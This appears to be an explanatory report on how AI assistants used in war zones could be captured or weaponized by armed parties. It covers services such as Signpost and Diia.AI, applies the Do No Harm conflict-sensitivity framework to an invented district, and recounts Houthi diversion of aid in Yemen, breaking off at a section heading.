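# How AI services deployed in armed conflict can be captured or weaponized

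## AI assistants in war zones: who runs them and how they work

An AI assistant is a service that answers questions, translates, sorts requests or carries out tasks for its users. It uses a language model, a program that has learned to write replies by training on very large amounts of text. In wars, people use these assistants for ordinary and urgent problems, such as finding an open clinic, replacing lost papers or wording a funding report in English. Aid agencies, volunteers, governments and civilians all use them within reach of armed parties. An armed party is a state force or organised armed group that takes part in the conflict, together with the authorities it controls.

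### Four kinds of service

What an armed party could do with an assistant depends first on who operates it. For example, the International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid agency that works with people in conflicts and disasters, leads Signpost, which began in 2015. The IRC's research chief, Annan (2026), in *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why*, put Signpost's reach at 20 million people. Nearly 591,000 of them had one-to-one guidance from a moderator, so most of that reach comes from published information rather than conversations. Cisco's *Connecting People to Humanitarian Assistance With Responsible AI* (2026) puts Signpost's coverage at more than 20 countries and 12 languages, while the IRC's own page gives nearly 30 countries and 25 languages.

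The AI part of Signpost is newer and smaller. After a six-month safety trial of an earlier assistant, the IRC began a pilot of SignpostChat in Mexico in July 2026, away from any front line. Messages arrive in a shared queue, where the software tags each one by topic and estimates its risk. It answers some questions alone, answers others but flags them for later review, and passes the most sensitive to a caseworker. According to Cisco, which has funded Signpost since its early days, most people now get a first reply in under ten seconds, instead of waiting hours or sometimes days.

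People in war zones use commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT even though no one has deployed them there. In Sudan, the Emergency Response Rooms, a volunteer network that coordinates relief through WhatsApp groups, have helped more than 11.5 million people since 2023, according to the journal Alternatives Humanitaires (2026). *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (Ali, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 of 89 volunteers surveyed used generative AI for this work, mostly ChatGPT and Gemini on their own phones. These volunteers use the AI companies' services directly, without an aid agency as intermediary.

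Some assistants serve only an agency's staff. UNHCR (2026), the UN refugee agency, describes its internal assistant SHAPE as a secure platform that searches databases, guidance and country documents, and analyses field reports. Staff used it to help draft the agency's 2026–2029 strategy for Bangladesh, and people checked the results. Refugees don't use SHAPE themselves, but a leak could still harm them. UNHCR warns that giving AI access to its systems must not expose people's ethnicity, religion or reasons for seeking asylum.

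Diia.AI is the wartime Ukrainian government's assistant on Diia, the app and web portal through which Ukrainians deal with the state. It appeared on the portal in September 2025, and the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine announced its arrival in the phone app the following May in *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). A user who asks for a residency certificate in the chat receives one within minutes. By March 2026, more than 200,000 people had used the assistant and obtained over 6,000 certificates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026).

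The Ukrainian state, an armed party to the conflict, controls Diia.AI from the start. This does not imply misuse, but it means an auditor should ask what else the state could do with the data and what an enemy could do after breaking in. A break-in is a real risk, since the ministry's *Ukrainian cyber resilience in focus* (2026) ranks Ukraine among the world's top five targets for hackers.

### How far use has spread, and the money behind it

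In January 2026 the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, which trains aid workers, and the non-profit Data Friendly Space surveyed 1,729 people in more than 120 countries. *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports that 95.3 percent had used AI tools for work and 75 percent used them daily or weekly. People who use AI are probably more likely to answer a voluntary survey about it, so the true shares may well be lower.

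In the survey, some 68 percent of those using AI at work relied on commercial tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot, so commercial chatbots are the usual choice in aid organisations too. About 30 percent used AI agents, software that takes actions on a user's behalf. Only 23.3 percent said their organisation had a formal AI policy. Local organisations had the highest daily use, but only 13 percent of their respondents reported a policy, compared with 39 percent in UN agencies.

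This growth has coincided with a collapse in funding. Devex's *How humanitarian funding collapsed in 2025*, using figures from the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA), reports that the money received for humanitarian action fell from $43.3 billion in 2022 to $37 billion in 2024 and $20.5 billion in 2025. In its *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (December 2025), OCHA counted 239 million people in need and planned to help 135 million of them with $33 billion.

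Funding has since partly recovered. By 7 December 2026, donors had covered about 71 percent of that year's appeal, according to Reuters' *UN raises 2027 aid appeal to $37 billion* (2026). The 2025 appeal was much larger, at $45.37 billion, and was 23.4 percent funded at the end of that October, according to OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2025 Monthly Updates* (2025). Despite the recovery, 31 million people in severe need received no aid in 2026. Global Issues' *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027* (2026) reports that OCHA blames both underfunding and lack of access.

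The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* calls AI "the technology of humanitarian austerity", and Annan puts the cuts at the centre of the moral case for using it. An agency that has lost staff would understandably want software to take the first round of questions, but it is hard to say how much of the uptake the cuts explain. In the mid-2025 edition of the survey, 93 percent of respondents had already used AI tools.

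### The path of one question

Signpost's *A Non-Technical Explainer* follows an example user, Abbas, a 29-year-old man in Baghdad who wants to know how to get a passport. The guide describes an earlier version of the assistant than the one in Mexico, but the steps fairly represent how an agency's assistant works.

Abbas types his question into WhatsApp. The message travels over the mobile network and through WhatsApp's systems to the agency's server. There, a component called the router classifies the request and picks out the search words. Software converts these words into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and compares it with similar lists for almost 30,000 articles that Signpost has written. It then returns the text of the closest passages. This step, in which the assistant looks things up in a fixed library before it answers, is called retrieval.

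The server then combines the passages, the question and 166 standing instructions into one message and sends it to the language model. One instruction requires the model to state that it has no answer if the articles don't contain one. A second automatic check then compares the draft with 58 rules and rewrites anything that breaks them. Abbas sees the answer and its sources a few seconds after asking. An agency may also log the exchange and have a person review it.

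In a country that drafts men for a war, a 29-year-old who asks about passports may be revealing that he plans to leave, though the question would matter little to anyone in peacetime. The table shows who could learn of his plans, or interfere, at each link.

| Link | Who can see | Who can alter | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Anyone who holds it unlocked, including a soldier at a checkpoint | The same people, by writing in the owner's name | Anyone who takes it away |
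| Mobile network | The operator, and any armed party that controls it: number, time and rough location, plus the text of an ordinary SMS | The operator, for an ordinary SMS; an encrypted message resists this | The operator, by choice or under orders |
| Messaging platform | The company: which accounts are in contact, and when | The company, in principle, by changing its software | The company, by suspending an account; a state, by blocking the app |
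| Agency server | Technicians, the hosting company, an intruder: the full text | Anyone who can change the instructions or rules | The agency, its host, or an authority that seizes the machine |
| Document retrieval | Whoever runs the search software: the search words | Editors, and the offices that supply their facts | Editors, by removing an article |
| Model provider | The provider, within the limits of its contract: everything in the combined message | The provider, by changing the model | The provider, by closing an account or a region |
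| Stored log | Staff with access, an intruder, a court or ministry that obtains it | Anyone with permission to edit it | Anyone who deletes an entry, which hides it from later review |
| Human reviewer | The reviewer: usually the whole conversation | The reviewer, in the reply | The reviewer, by leaving it unanswered |

WhatsApp's encryption stops the network operator from reading the message, but the message becomes readable text once it reaches the agency, because the assistant has to read it to answer. Before that point, the metadata (data about the message, such as sender, time and place) is still exposed, and it can be enough to do harm. A suspicious commander with access to it could see that one phone in a particular village keeps contacting an aid agency, even without reading the conversation.

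The document library is a greater risk than people usually assume, because someone who changes a single article changes the answer for everyone who asks about that subject, without touching the model or reading any messages. Articles about permits and open clinics also depend on information from local offices, and an armed party may run some of those offices.

Services differ widely in their arrangements with the model provider, the company or body that runs the language model. The International Rescue Committee's chatbot for teachers, aprendIA, uses OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to Alternatives Humanitaires, Signpost has combined several language models since 2024. Using several models can reduce disruption if one company withdraws, but more companies may then receive users' text.

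According to Lviv IT Cluster (2025), Diia.AI removes personal data from a request before sending it to Google's Gemini model, which receives only something like "the user wants to open a business". Diia then adds the personal details to the reply on its own systems. According to the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, data from state registries stays off Google's cloud, and every query passes through a guardrail, a separate check against a written policy. This design limits what Google learns about a user but places no comparable limit on the Ukrainian state, which runs Diia.

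Logs are easy to overlook because a promise about one copy of the data may not cover the others. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine states that Diia.AI's model does not store users' data. According to the OECD, users can mark the assistant's answers as effective or ineffective and explain why, and the developers use these comments to adjust it. Both statements can be true because the feedback can be stored on a different system from the model.

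Human reviewers catch what software misses, but they can be coerced. According to Annan, many of Signpost's moderators are displaced people themselves. They understand the questions from experience, but they may also have relatives or a house in territory that an armed party controls. A volunteer using a commercial chatbot has no human reviewer, agency server or curated library. Messages go from the phone through the network to the company, and a copy of the conversation often stays in the app's history.

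### Capture, weaponization and ordinary error

Capture means that an armed party gains control over a service, its data, its staff or the choice of whom it serves. Suppose a local authority lets the passport assistant operate only if the authority picks the moderators. The moderators it picks then read Abbas's questions, even though the software is unchanged and he may still get a correct answer.

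Weaponization means using a service or its data to harm people or gain military advantage, whether or not anyone has taken control of the service from its operator. For example, an officer weaponizes an assistant if he poses as a displaced person, asks it where families are sheltering, and then has men arrested there. This is weaponization even though the agency still runs the service and the assistant answered accurately.

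An ordinary error can occur without hostile intent. If the passport office closed last week and nobody updated the article, Abbas crosses a dangerous city for nothing. This report separates error from capture because they need different remedies. Better editing fixes a stale article but does little against an authority that chooses the editors. The terms do not rank the harm, since a stale article may be worse for Abbas than a captured service that answers correctly. Error and capture can also look identical from outside, and only a record of who edited the article, and at whose request, will show whether an official ordered the change that made it wrong.

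### Neutrality, and why armed parties have to believe in it

Aid agencies work under four principles, which *Lost in digital translation?* (Devidal, 2024) lists as humanity, impartiality, neutrality and independence. Humanity means relieving suffering, which is the purpose of the work. Impartiality means helping according to need alone. When funding cuts forced agencies to choose whom to help, OCHA invoked this principle and called for them to reach those in most urgent distress first. Neutrality means not taking sides in hostilities or political controversies. Independence means making decisions free of political, military or economic control.

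An organisation can meet one of the principles without meeting another. An agency that delivers equal amounts of food to both sides of a front looks neutral, but it is not impartial if only one side is starving. A charity with its own money and no government behind it is independent but may still favour one side.

These moral commitments also have a practical use. Armed parties control the roads, checkpoints and permits, so an unarmed agency gets through only if they let it. Negotiating that permission is a specialised job. *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do* (2024) studies the people who do it, drawing on interviews with 14 of them about their work and their experience with AI tools. A commander has reason to let a convoy pass if he expects it to feed civilians, and to stop it if he thinks it will supply or inform his enemy. Because he acts on what he believes, an agency that is neutral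 but looks partisan can still lose access.

An AI assistant gives a commander more grounds for doubting an aid agency's neutrality. It may call a disputed town by the other side's name, and screenshots of that answer can spread widely. The model may belong to a company from a country that arms his opponent. Devidal, an adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, argues that competition and the pursuit of relevance too often drive digital projects, while humanitarian principles are left as afterthoughts. Companies that sell chatbots have generally not promised neutrality, so an agency that builds on one has to answer for a component it does not control. The consequences can extend well beyond the chat service, because a commander who decides that the assistant reports to his enemy can stop the same agency's food trucks.

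## Analysing how a service can worsen a conflict

Aid agencies dealt with suspicious commanders long before chatbots existed. In 1993 a group of donors, UN bodies and charities began a joint project to find out how their work affected the wars around it. The project produced the Do No Harm framework, a method for tracing how aid strengthens or weakens divisions in a conflict. *Do No Harm* (Anderson, 1999) argued that aid given during a conflict cannot stay separate from it, and that the same programme often worsens the fighting in some ways while helping people to disengage in others. The book popularised what aid workers now call conflict sensitivity, which means understanding a conflict and one's own effect on it, then acting to avoid making it worse.

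Aid can be a very large prize in a poor country. One agency in the project estimated that militias looted $400 million in aid in a single rampage. Another agency provided 90 percent of local jobs in a sizable region for several years.

### The seven steps

CDA Collaborative Learning Projects' *The Do No Harm Handbook* (2004) gives the method in seven steps:

1. Identify which conflicts in the area are violent or could become so.
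2. List the dividers, the things that set the groups against each other.
3. List the connectors, the things that still link them.
4. Break the aid programme down into its details, such as where it works, whom it hires and how it picks recipients.
5. Work out how each detail affects the dividers and connectors.
6. Think of other ways to do whatever is causing harm.
7. Check those alternatives for side effects, then redesign the programme.

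Anderson's book had only three steps, and the project added the others after field trials in twelve conflict areas. Step 1 keeps the analysis manageable. Anderson (2000), in *Options for Aid in Conflict*, describes a programme that repaired state schools but not religious ones. One school director complained of discrimination. The staff agreed that this raised a question of fairness, but they left it out of the conflict analysis because religion played no part in the country's violence. By the same test, an assistant that works badly on old phones is unfair, but it is a conflict risk mainly if one side owns most of the old phones. The test can miss risks, because a new inequality can start a new fight where violence is normal. In one town, residents who received no survival kits began a gun battle with the displaced people who did.

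Lists of dividers and connectors have to be specific. Wallace (2015), in *From Principle to Practice*, warns against labelling whole groups, since what matters is what people do. Women's groups, for example, often appear on lists of connectors. Tutsi and Hutu widows in Rwanda started a hostel together, but a women's credit group that draws members only from one side's neighbourhoods can deepen a division. Wallace also tells agencies to leave themselves off both lists, because most automatically count themselves as connectors and then can't see the harm they do. The designers of an AI assistant would probably make the same mistake.

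According to the handbook's advice for step 4, a whole programme never goes wrong, only some of its details do. This makes the method useful to an auditor, who can rarely cancel a service but can often change how it hires or what it stores.

### Five ways that resources feed a conflict

A resource transfer is any route by which what an aid project brings in affects the conflict. CDA had food, wells and jobs in mind, so applying the idea to an AI assistant means arguing by analogy. An assistant brings in at least five resources:

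- **Information**, such as which clinics are open.
- **Priority**, meaning a place in the queue for human help.
- **Data** about its users. Control of such data was at the centre of a dispute between the World Food Programme and the authorities in northern Yemen.
- **Contact with outsiders** whom the local authority doesn't control.
- **Recognition**, because an assistant that sends people to an office for a permit treats whoever runs that office as the government.

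CDA found five patterns in how resources affect conflicts, and each has a likely counterpart in an AI service.

Theft is the most familiar way a service can worsen a conflict. Wallace describes an agency whose water project kept stalling because fighters stole the pipe sockets, which were the right size for homemade bombs. The thefts stopped when the agency switched to another size of pipe. According to Wallace, a thief needs knowledge of what is there, goods of value, an opportunity, and confidence of getting away with it, and removing any one of these makes theft much harder. The conversation log is the obvious thing to steal from an AI assistant. An armed party can also take other people's places in the queue by pressing staff to move its own people up.

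**Distribution effects** arise when aid reaches some groups and not others in a pattern that matches the divisions of the conflict. They often start with a small, sensible decision. Anderson describes an agency that unintentionally came to favour one ethnic group. It recruited its first local staff through agricultural colleges, where that group predominated. Those employees recruited people they knew, until several hundred staff came from the group. They chose villages of the same group and helped friends to found partner charities. The agency also helped farmers to bypass the traders, many of whom belonged to the other group. An assistant could develop a similar bias if its builders start with the language they can test most easily, because its testers, articles and caseworkers would then all come from the community that speaks it.

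**Market effects** are changes in prices, wages and profits. When one agency bought grain from local farmers to use as aid, they grew far more, and its purchases rose from several dozen tons a year to probably 700. The local military taxed the grain at about 10 percent, and its collectors rode along with the agency's trucks. An AI assistant has smaller market effects, but if it names only some of the drivers, pharmacies or money changers in a town, it sends them customers, and an armed party may tax their earnings or own the businesses.

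**Substitution effects** occur when an agency takes over work that local bodies would otherwise do. According to Wallace, some authorities gradually drop a public service because they know charities will take it over, and spend the savings on their forces. A ministry could close its telephone helpline once an AI assistant answers the same questions. If the agency later lost its funding, people would have neither the helpline nor the assistant.

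**Legitimization effects** occur when aid strengthens one authority's claim to rule, or weakens another's. In one of Anderson's cases, a field director offered money to anyone who could prove they ran a local charity. Many of the organisations that came forward were fronts for militia commanders, who used the money to win over communities and supply their troops. An assistant faces this problem whenever it explains an armed party's rule. Telling people to carry the party's travel permit helps to make the permit normal, but if the assistant doesn't mention it, someone may be arrested at a checkpoint. The safer answer is usually to state who demands the permit and what happens to people without one, and to avoid calling it the law.

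Wallace reports that distribution and legitimization effects worsen or ease divisions far more often than the other three.

### What people conclude from an agency's behaviour

People also judge an agency by how it behaves. CDA first called these judgements implicit ethical messages, and the handbook lists seven kinds. If an agency hires armed guards, people may conclude that weapons determine who gets food. If it evacuates foreign staff and leaves local staff behind, they may conclude that some lives matter more than others. But some workshop participants saw armed guards as a sign that law and order would hold inside the agency's compound. Because interpretations vary, an agency has to ask people how they see its conduct.

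Trainers found the word "implicit" hard to explain, and Wallace's guide replaces the seven messages with four headings: respect, accountability, fairness and transparency. All four apply to an assistant. A caseworker who tells a family that "the system" put them at the back of the queue is denying responsibility, which the handbook lists under powerlessness. Fighters often excuse themselves the same way, by saying someone else made them do it.

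Explaining how aid is allocated can do a lot to reduce conflict. During one drought, communities left off the distribution plan looted food convoys and threatened staff. The violence eased only when aid teams met with them and explained the maps behind the decisions. An agency whose software ranks requests by urgency should be able to explain the ranking just as plainly.

### Where information differs from food

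When a militia takes a sack of grain, a family goes without it and the warehouse count shows the loss. Information can be copied without loss, so an assistant can give the same clinic's address to 100,000 people. Anderson and Wallace's *Challenges for Food Aid in Conflict Situations* describes a case that comes close to this, in which the World Food Programme handed out seeds in Afghanistan. One group could control the seeds in the first year, but farmers then grew and traded more until the price fell and everyone had access.

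An armed party therefore gains little by stealing public information. It gains more by altering the information or cutting people off from it. It can also ask for the information, like the officer who poses as a displaced person. Priority in the queue is much more like food, because a caseworker who spends an hour with one family can't give that hour to another. The lessons about fair distribution apply to the queue almost unchanged.

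A thief can steal personal data by copying it. The original log stays where it was, so no stock count will reveal the theft. Some defences that protect goods would make data easier to steal. In Cambodia, an agency carried its payroll from the airport in many small vehicles on different routes, so that robbers could get only a bag or two. If an agency spreads copies of a log across several offices, a thief needs to reach only one of them. Other defences can be adapted to data. The Red Cross in Somalia cut blankets in half before handing them out, which ruined their resale value, and families sewed them back together. The equivalent for an assistant is data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping only the data a task requires, so that there is less worth stealing.

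A stolen log can also go on doing harm after the service has closed. A record of who asked about leaving the country could identify a person years later, perhaps to a different authority. *Reclaiming Conflict Sensitivity* (Jean, 2025) makes this point about biometric registration, which creates digital identities that can outlast the aid operation and expose refugees to surveillance or political targeting. This limits the handbook's rule that a harmful programme needs adapting rather than stopping, because an agency that changes what it records still can't recall a copy that someone already has. Agencies should therefore analyse their data practices before launch, even though they can correct many of their other choices later as they gain experience.

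### A worked example: one district, two languages, two authorities

Suppose an agency plans an assistant for an invented district of 100,000 people. About 60,000 speak the valley language and 40,000 the hill language. The government holds the town and the valley, while an armed movement called the Front holds the hills. Language and territory mostly coincide, but 10,000 hill speakers have fled to the government-held town. People will use a messaging app to ask the assistant about clinics, water, lost papers and aid. It will answer routine questions and pass urgent ones to six caseworkers.

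The dangerous conflict is between the government and the Front. Shopkeepers in the town also quarrel with street traders, but never violently, so the analysis leaves those quarrels out. The main dividers are the town checkpoint, where soldiers stop people who speak the hill language, and the difficulty hill speakers have in getting state papers. The connectors are a weekly market at the bridge, midwives who cross the front line to attend births, and a committee from both communities that keeps a shared water pump running.

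Each detail of the agency's plan has an innocent explanation. The agency recruited through the town's university, so five of the six caseworkers speak only the valley language. The hill language is a low-resource language, with little digital text for training and testing, so the language model handles it poorly. The government's health office supplies the list of clinics. The service keeps full conversations for a year in case someone complains. The Front will allow the service in the hills only if the Front can approve the caseworkers who handle messages from there.

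These details divide people along the same lines as the conflict. Hill speakers wait longer and get worse answers. The health office leaves out clinics in the Front's territory, so the assistant sends hill families through the checkpoint to the town. The log would show which displaced people have asked about relatives living under the Front.

The agency then looks for alternatives and tests each one. It could hire more caseworkers who speak the hill language, but some would have family in the hills whom the Front could threaten. It could ask users for their mother tongue to check that both groups get equal service, but this would create a list of people by community. Counting messages in each language and storing only the totals would be a safer way to check. The midwives could check the clinic list, since both sides trust them. But Wallace notes that people who keep up links across a front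 line often fear exposure, so the agency shouldn't publish the midwives' names.

Anderson describes a precedent for the Front's demand. A militia had claimed the right to appoint all of an agency's local staff. The agency negotiated a hiring committee on which a military representative sat beside church leaders and other civilians. The committee later fired one of its own appointees, who had let a soldier use aid for his own purposes. The militia seems to have accepted the committee because taking part gave it legitimacy, which was a drawback of the solution. An agency running an assistant would also have to ensure that no committee member could read the assistant's conversations.

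The table ranks the remaining risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and whether anyone could undo it. Slow answers for hill speakers would come first if the risks were ranked by likelihood alone.

| Rank | Risk | Pattern | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The government obtains the log and identifies displaced people with relatives in the hills | Theft | Arrests could follow, and nobody can recall a copy |
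| 2 | The Front approves caseworkers, then uses them to read messages and decide who gets help | Legitimization and theft | The Front has already made the demand, and agreeing would amount to capture |
| 3 | A one-sided clinic list sends hill families through the checkpoint | Distribution and legitimization | Soldiers could detain people, but the agency can correct the list quickly |
| 4 | Hill speakers get slower and worse answers | Distribution | Almost certain, and it feeds an old grievance, but hiring and testing can reduce it |
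| 5 | Both authorities close their own information desks | Substitution | The harm builds slowly, and the agency can see it coming |
| 6 | The assistant sends customers to businesses that pay one side | Market | The sums are probably small |

### Criticisms of the method

Some aid workers find the five patterns too simple and worry that they will miss something important. Others find the analysis too slow. Wallace replies that the patterns lead to improvements people can observe, and that users get faster with practice. Both replies rest on the experience of people who already use the method. CDA's handbook uses the term "indications" of harm rather than "indicators" to avoid suggesting that anyone can scientifically isolate a single cause. The framework is therefore useful for finding risks, but not for estimating how often they occur.

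A more serious complaint is that agencies praise conflict sensitivity but apply it unevenly. Jean, who has run more than 25 Do No Harm workshops, blames pressure to respond quickly, tight budgets, poor coordination, too little contact with the communities concerned, and reliance on intermediaries. Only one of those workshops, in Kyiv in 2016, brought programme staff together with the operational staff who handle work such as procurement and security. This gap matters for AI because the people who buy the software and sign the contract make many of the decisions that the framework is meant to examine. Jean argues that conflict sensitivity should cover an agency's policies on AI as well as its programmes. Researchers have begun to test language models for conflict sensitivity, but in the invented district most of the danger came from staffing, sources and storage.

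*Conflict sensitivity/Do No Harm (DNH) in development, humanitarian, and peacebuilding practice*, a 2023 editorial in the journal Development in Practice, is harsher. It calls the method's application "uneven at best, and its impact marginal", and suggests that agencies most often skip step 5, tracing how a programme interacts with the conflict. It cites the Taliban's return to power in Afghanistan and the war in Sudan as recent failures. These are weak tests of the method, since CDA has always held that aid alone neither causes nor ends wars. The editorial's other evidence is stronger, but it can't show whether the method fails when people use it or whether they seldom use it properly. In the method's defence, the editorial points out that the once radical idea that well-meant aid can fuel a conflict is now mainstream and often a condition of funding.

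Critics also argue that the framework pays too little attention to power. An agency can balance its hiring and its languages while one side still controls the territory. This is a fair objection to a purely technical review of an assistant, since better translation in the invented district would not affect the checkpoint.

In *Doing the wrong things for the right reasons?*, Johnston and Johnsøn (2014) report from a survey of practitioners that agencies prioritise minimising their own fiduciary risk, the risk of having to answer for lost or misused money. They call this a skewed and narrow understanding of "do no harm". Their subject was corruption control, and agencies do have good reason to guard their money, since stolen aid can pay for weapons. But an agency focused on fiduciary risk would probably overlook the worst risk in the table, that someone copies the log, because this harms the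 people named in it without any money going missing.

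## How armed groups and governments have diverted aid

Aid diversion means keeping aid from its intended recipients by taking, taxing or redirecting it. Gunmen sometimes loot warehouses, but an authority that writes the list of recipients, picks the organisations that deliver the food and issues the travel permits can take more than a raid would, and can do so for years while the paperwork looks normal.

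Most of the examples here come from Yemen. The Houthis, an armed movement, seized the capital, Sana'a, from the internationally recognised government in late 2014 and now govern most of the country's people. A Saudi-led coalition backs the recognised government. *Houthi Diversion of Humanitarian Assistance in Yemen* (2024) is a large collection of evidence published by the Counter Extremism Project, an advocacy group that wants sanctions on the officials involved. Its own conclusions should therefore be read with caution, but it quotes at length from UN investigators, rights groups and news agencies.

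### Lists, partners, permits and money

Whoever writes a beneficiary list, the record of people registered for or receiving aid, decides where the food goes. In Houthi-held northern Yemen, many of these lists have come from SCMCHA, a council the Houthis created to supervise aid. Aid workers told Human Rights Watch that agencies were supposed to verify the names but rarely did. The Counter Extremism Project cites rights groups that found the families of dead fighters on the lists, so food aid was in effect life insurance for Houthi soldiers. UN investigators found families who could get aid only if they sent a child to fight.

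Officials can also pad a list with people who never receive the food. An editor at a Houthi-run newspaper told the Associated Press that hundreds of its staff had been listed for more than a year as recipients of food baskets, but that few of them ever received one (Michael, 2018, *AP Investigation*). The investigation drew on more than 70 interviews in six provinces and found diversion on every side of the war. In Taiz, a city mostly held by government forces, the manager of the official relief committee said that people with weapons got onto the lists and the poorest did not.

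Foreign agencies usually hire local organisations to distribute aid, and often hire other local firms to check on them. In the north, both need Houthi approval. When the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, sought contractors to audit its distributions in 2023, it required those in the north to hold a licence from SCMCHA, even though the audits were partly meant to detect SCMCHA's interference. Aid workers also told the Associated Press that Houthi leaders had blocked food deliveries in Hodeida province unless the UN used a foundation full of Houthi affiliates.

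Authorities make agencies accept these terms by controlling permits and visas. UN investigators reported that SCMCHA denied 90 percent of one organisation's travel requests after the organisation refused to follow Houthi directives. A senior aid official told Michael that his employees were reporting his conversations and emails to the Houthis. When he complained, the Houthis cancelled his visa. Authorities can similarly control what visitors see by requiring them to use escorts and designated transport. Yemeni media have reported that aid groups must rent armoured cars from two companies owned by relatives of Houthi leaders.

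Some authorities charge for access. In 2019 the head of SCMCHA proposed a 2 percent levy on all aid to Houthi areas, which Gulf News put at $60 million to $80 million. The Houthis dropped the idea in February 2020 after donors objected. For a time, three UN agencies also paid SCMCHA's leaders salaries of $10,000 a month each, and the UN refugee agency gave the council $1 million every three months for rent and running costs.

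A government can in effect tax aid by setting the exchange rate. Suppose a dollar buys 2,000 units of the local currency in the market, but the government makes aid agencies change their dollars at its central bank for 1,000. The agencies can then buy only half as much, and the bank gets each dollar for half its market value.

Outright seizure of aid makes the news partly because it is unusual. In January 2020 an armed group stormed a WFP warehouse in Hajjah, in northern Yemen, and took 127.5 tons of food. WFP estimated that more than nine times as much had disappeared quietly from distribution centres in Sana'a over two months of 2018.

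### Yemen: a dispute over who would hold the data

WFP discovered the Sana'a diversion by looking at what was on sale in the markets. Poor families often sell part of their ration to pay for medicine or rent, so WFP's staff expected single cans of oil and 10-kilo bags of pulses. They instead found oil in cartons of six and pulses in 50-kilo bags, according to The National's *UN food agency accuses Houthis of diverting relief supplies*. Food packed in bulk like this had probably never reached a family. WFP traced it to seven distribution centres, where its monitors photographed trucks taking food away.

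A survey then found that many registered people in the capital had not received their rations. Local officials had manipulated the selection of recipients and falsified distribution records. At least one local partner had committed fraud. That partner, which was tied to the Houthi education ministry, helped WFP reach up to three million people.

The World Food Programme (WFP) published these findings on 31 December 2018 in *WFP Demands Action After Uncovering Misuse of Food Relief*. It called for more monitoring, a new way of choosing recipients, and biometric registration throughout the country. Mohammed Ali al-Houthi, who headed the Houthis' Supreme Revolutionary Committee, replied that WFP had offered no proof. According to SBS, he also said he would welcome an independent inquiry.

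Biometric registration records a person's fingerprints, irises or face, so only that person can collect the ration. It makes invented names useless and stops people from registering twice. It can't stop a driver from taking a truck to the wrong place, although many uncollected rations would soon show that something was wrong. It can't correct a list that leaves out the hungriest people either, so WFP also wanted an independent exercise to identify who should be on it.

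*Biometrics disagreement leads to food aid suspension in Yemen* (Welsh, 2019) reports that talks with the Houthis about biometrics began in December 2017. WFP already used biometric registration in government areas, and in Aden it had removed ineligible people from the food aid lists. In early April 2019, Houthi leaders asked WFP to stop registering people in the north. Sources close to the talks told El Yaakoubi and Barrington, in *Yemen's Houthis and WFP dispute aid control as millions starve*, that the leaders had realised the system would bypass Sana'a's supervision.

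The Houthis wanted the Social Welfare Fund, a Yemeni agency based in Sana'a, to run the registration. Al-Houthi said that WFP insisted on controlling the data, in breach of Yemeni law. He said WFP had refused alternatives the Houthis proposed, such as cards for recipients or cash instead of food. He also pointed out that WFP took money from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, the leaders of the coalition bombing his side. WFP answered that its funding did not affect its independence.

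The objection had some substance, though it also suited people who benefited from the old lists. A foreign body with funding from one side would have held the fingerprints of millions of people living under the other. The Houthi proposal was a worse safeguard because it would have given the new register to the authorities whose officials had falsified the old records. Neither side publicly proposed a custodian that both could accept. People on the register also had reason to worry, because they could not change their fingerprints if someone hostile obtained them.

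On 20 June 2019 the World Food Programme suspended food aid to 850,000 people in Sana'a city. It kept up its nutrition programmes for malnourished children and for pregnant and nursing mothers, and offered to resume food aid once the Houthis agreed to the identification exercise and the biometric system. The two sides reached an agreement that August. But the system was still not running in Houthi areas by February 2020, according to Biometric Update's *WFP biometric aid delivery system still not fully launched in Yemen*, and a Houthi official still called WFP's control of the data illegal.

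By then the Houthis were blocking half of the UN's aid programmes to win more control and a share of the money, according to aid officials and internal documents described in *UN programs in Yemen blocked as Houthi rebels impede aid flow* (Michael, 2020). The same month, the United States threatened to stop its aid to Houthi areas. A Human Rights Watch report that year, summarised in the group's *Yemen*, also described interference with aid by the recognised government and by southern separatists backed by the United Arab Emirates.

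The Houthis later turned to detaining aid staff, seizing 13 UN employees in a wave of raids in June 2024. In early 2025 they detained seven WFP staff and another UN worker, and one of the WFP employees died in prison. That February, UN agencies halted their work in Saada, the Houthis' home province. In mid-March the Houthis took over a WFP warehouse there with about $1.6 million in supplies, according to Newsday, and WFP stopped sending new shipments to the north.

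In August 2025, WFP suspended its work in Houthi-held areas after the Houthis detained 38 of its employees in raids. The Houthis have accused UN staff of spying but offered no evidence. In January 2026, UN officials said WFP would end the contracts of its remaining 365 staff in northern Yemen by the end of March (Hallam, *Yemen*, 2026). They blamed both the detentions and a shortage of money.

By May, all UN activity in Houthi areas had stopped, according to the World Food Programme's *WFP Yemen Country Brief* (2026). About eight years after the talks on biometrics began, WFP has completed a new registration that collected data from more than 1.5 million people, but only in government territory.

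Conditions have since worsened. On 23 August 2026 the Houthis sent at least six detainees, including a UN employee and a UN consultant, to a special criminal prosecution service, according to Human Rights Watch's *Houthis Prosecute UN, Civil Society Staff in Yemen* (2026). In September, Houthi fighters captured the Red Sea coast. By late November renewed fighting had displaced more than 364,000 people, and the Houthis still held about 70 UN personnel, according to Xinhua's *Senior UN official calls for release of UN staff detained in Yemen* (2026).

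Mohammed al-Shami of the UN Human Rights Office, one of the people seized in June 2024, died in custody, and his family learned of it only about a month later. The UN Security Council condemned his death on 1 December, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council condemns death of staffer in Houthi detention* (2026).

### How much went missing in Yemen

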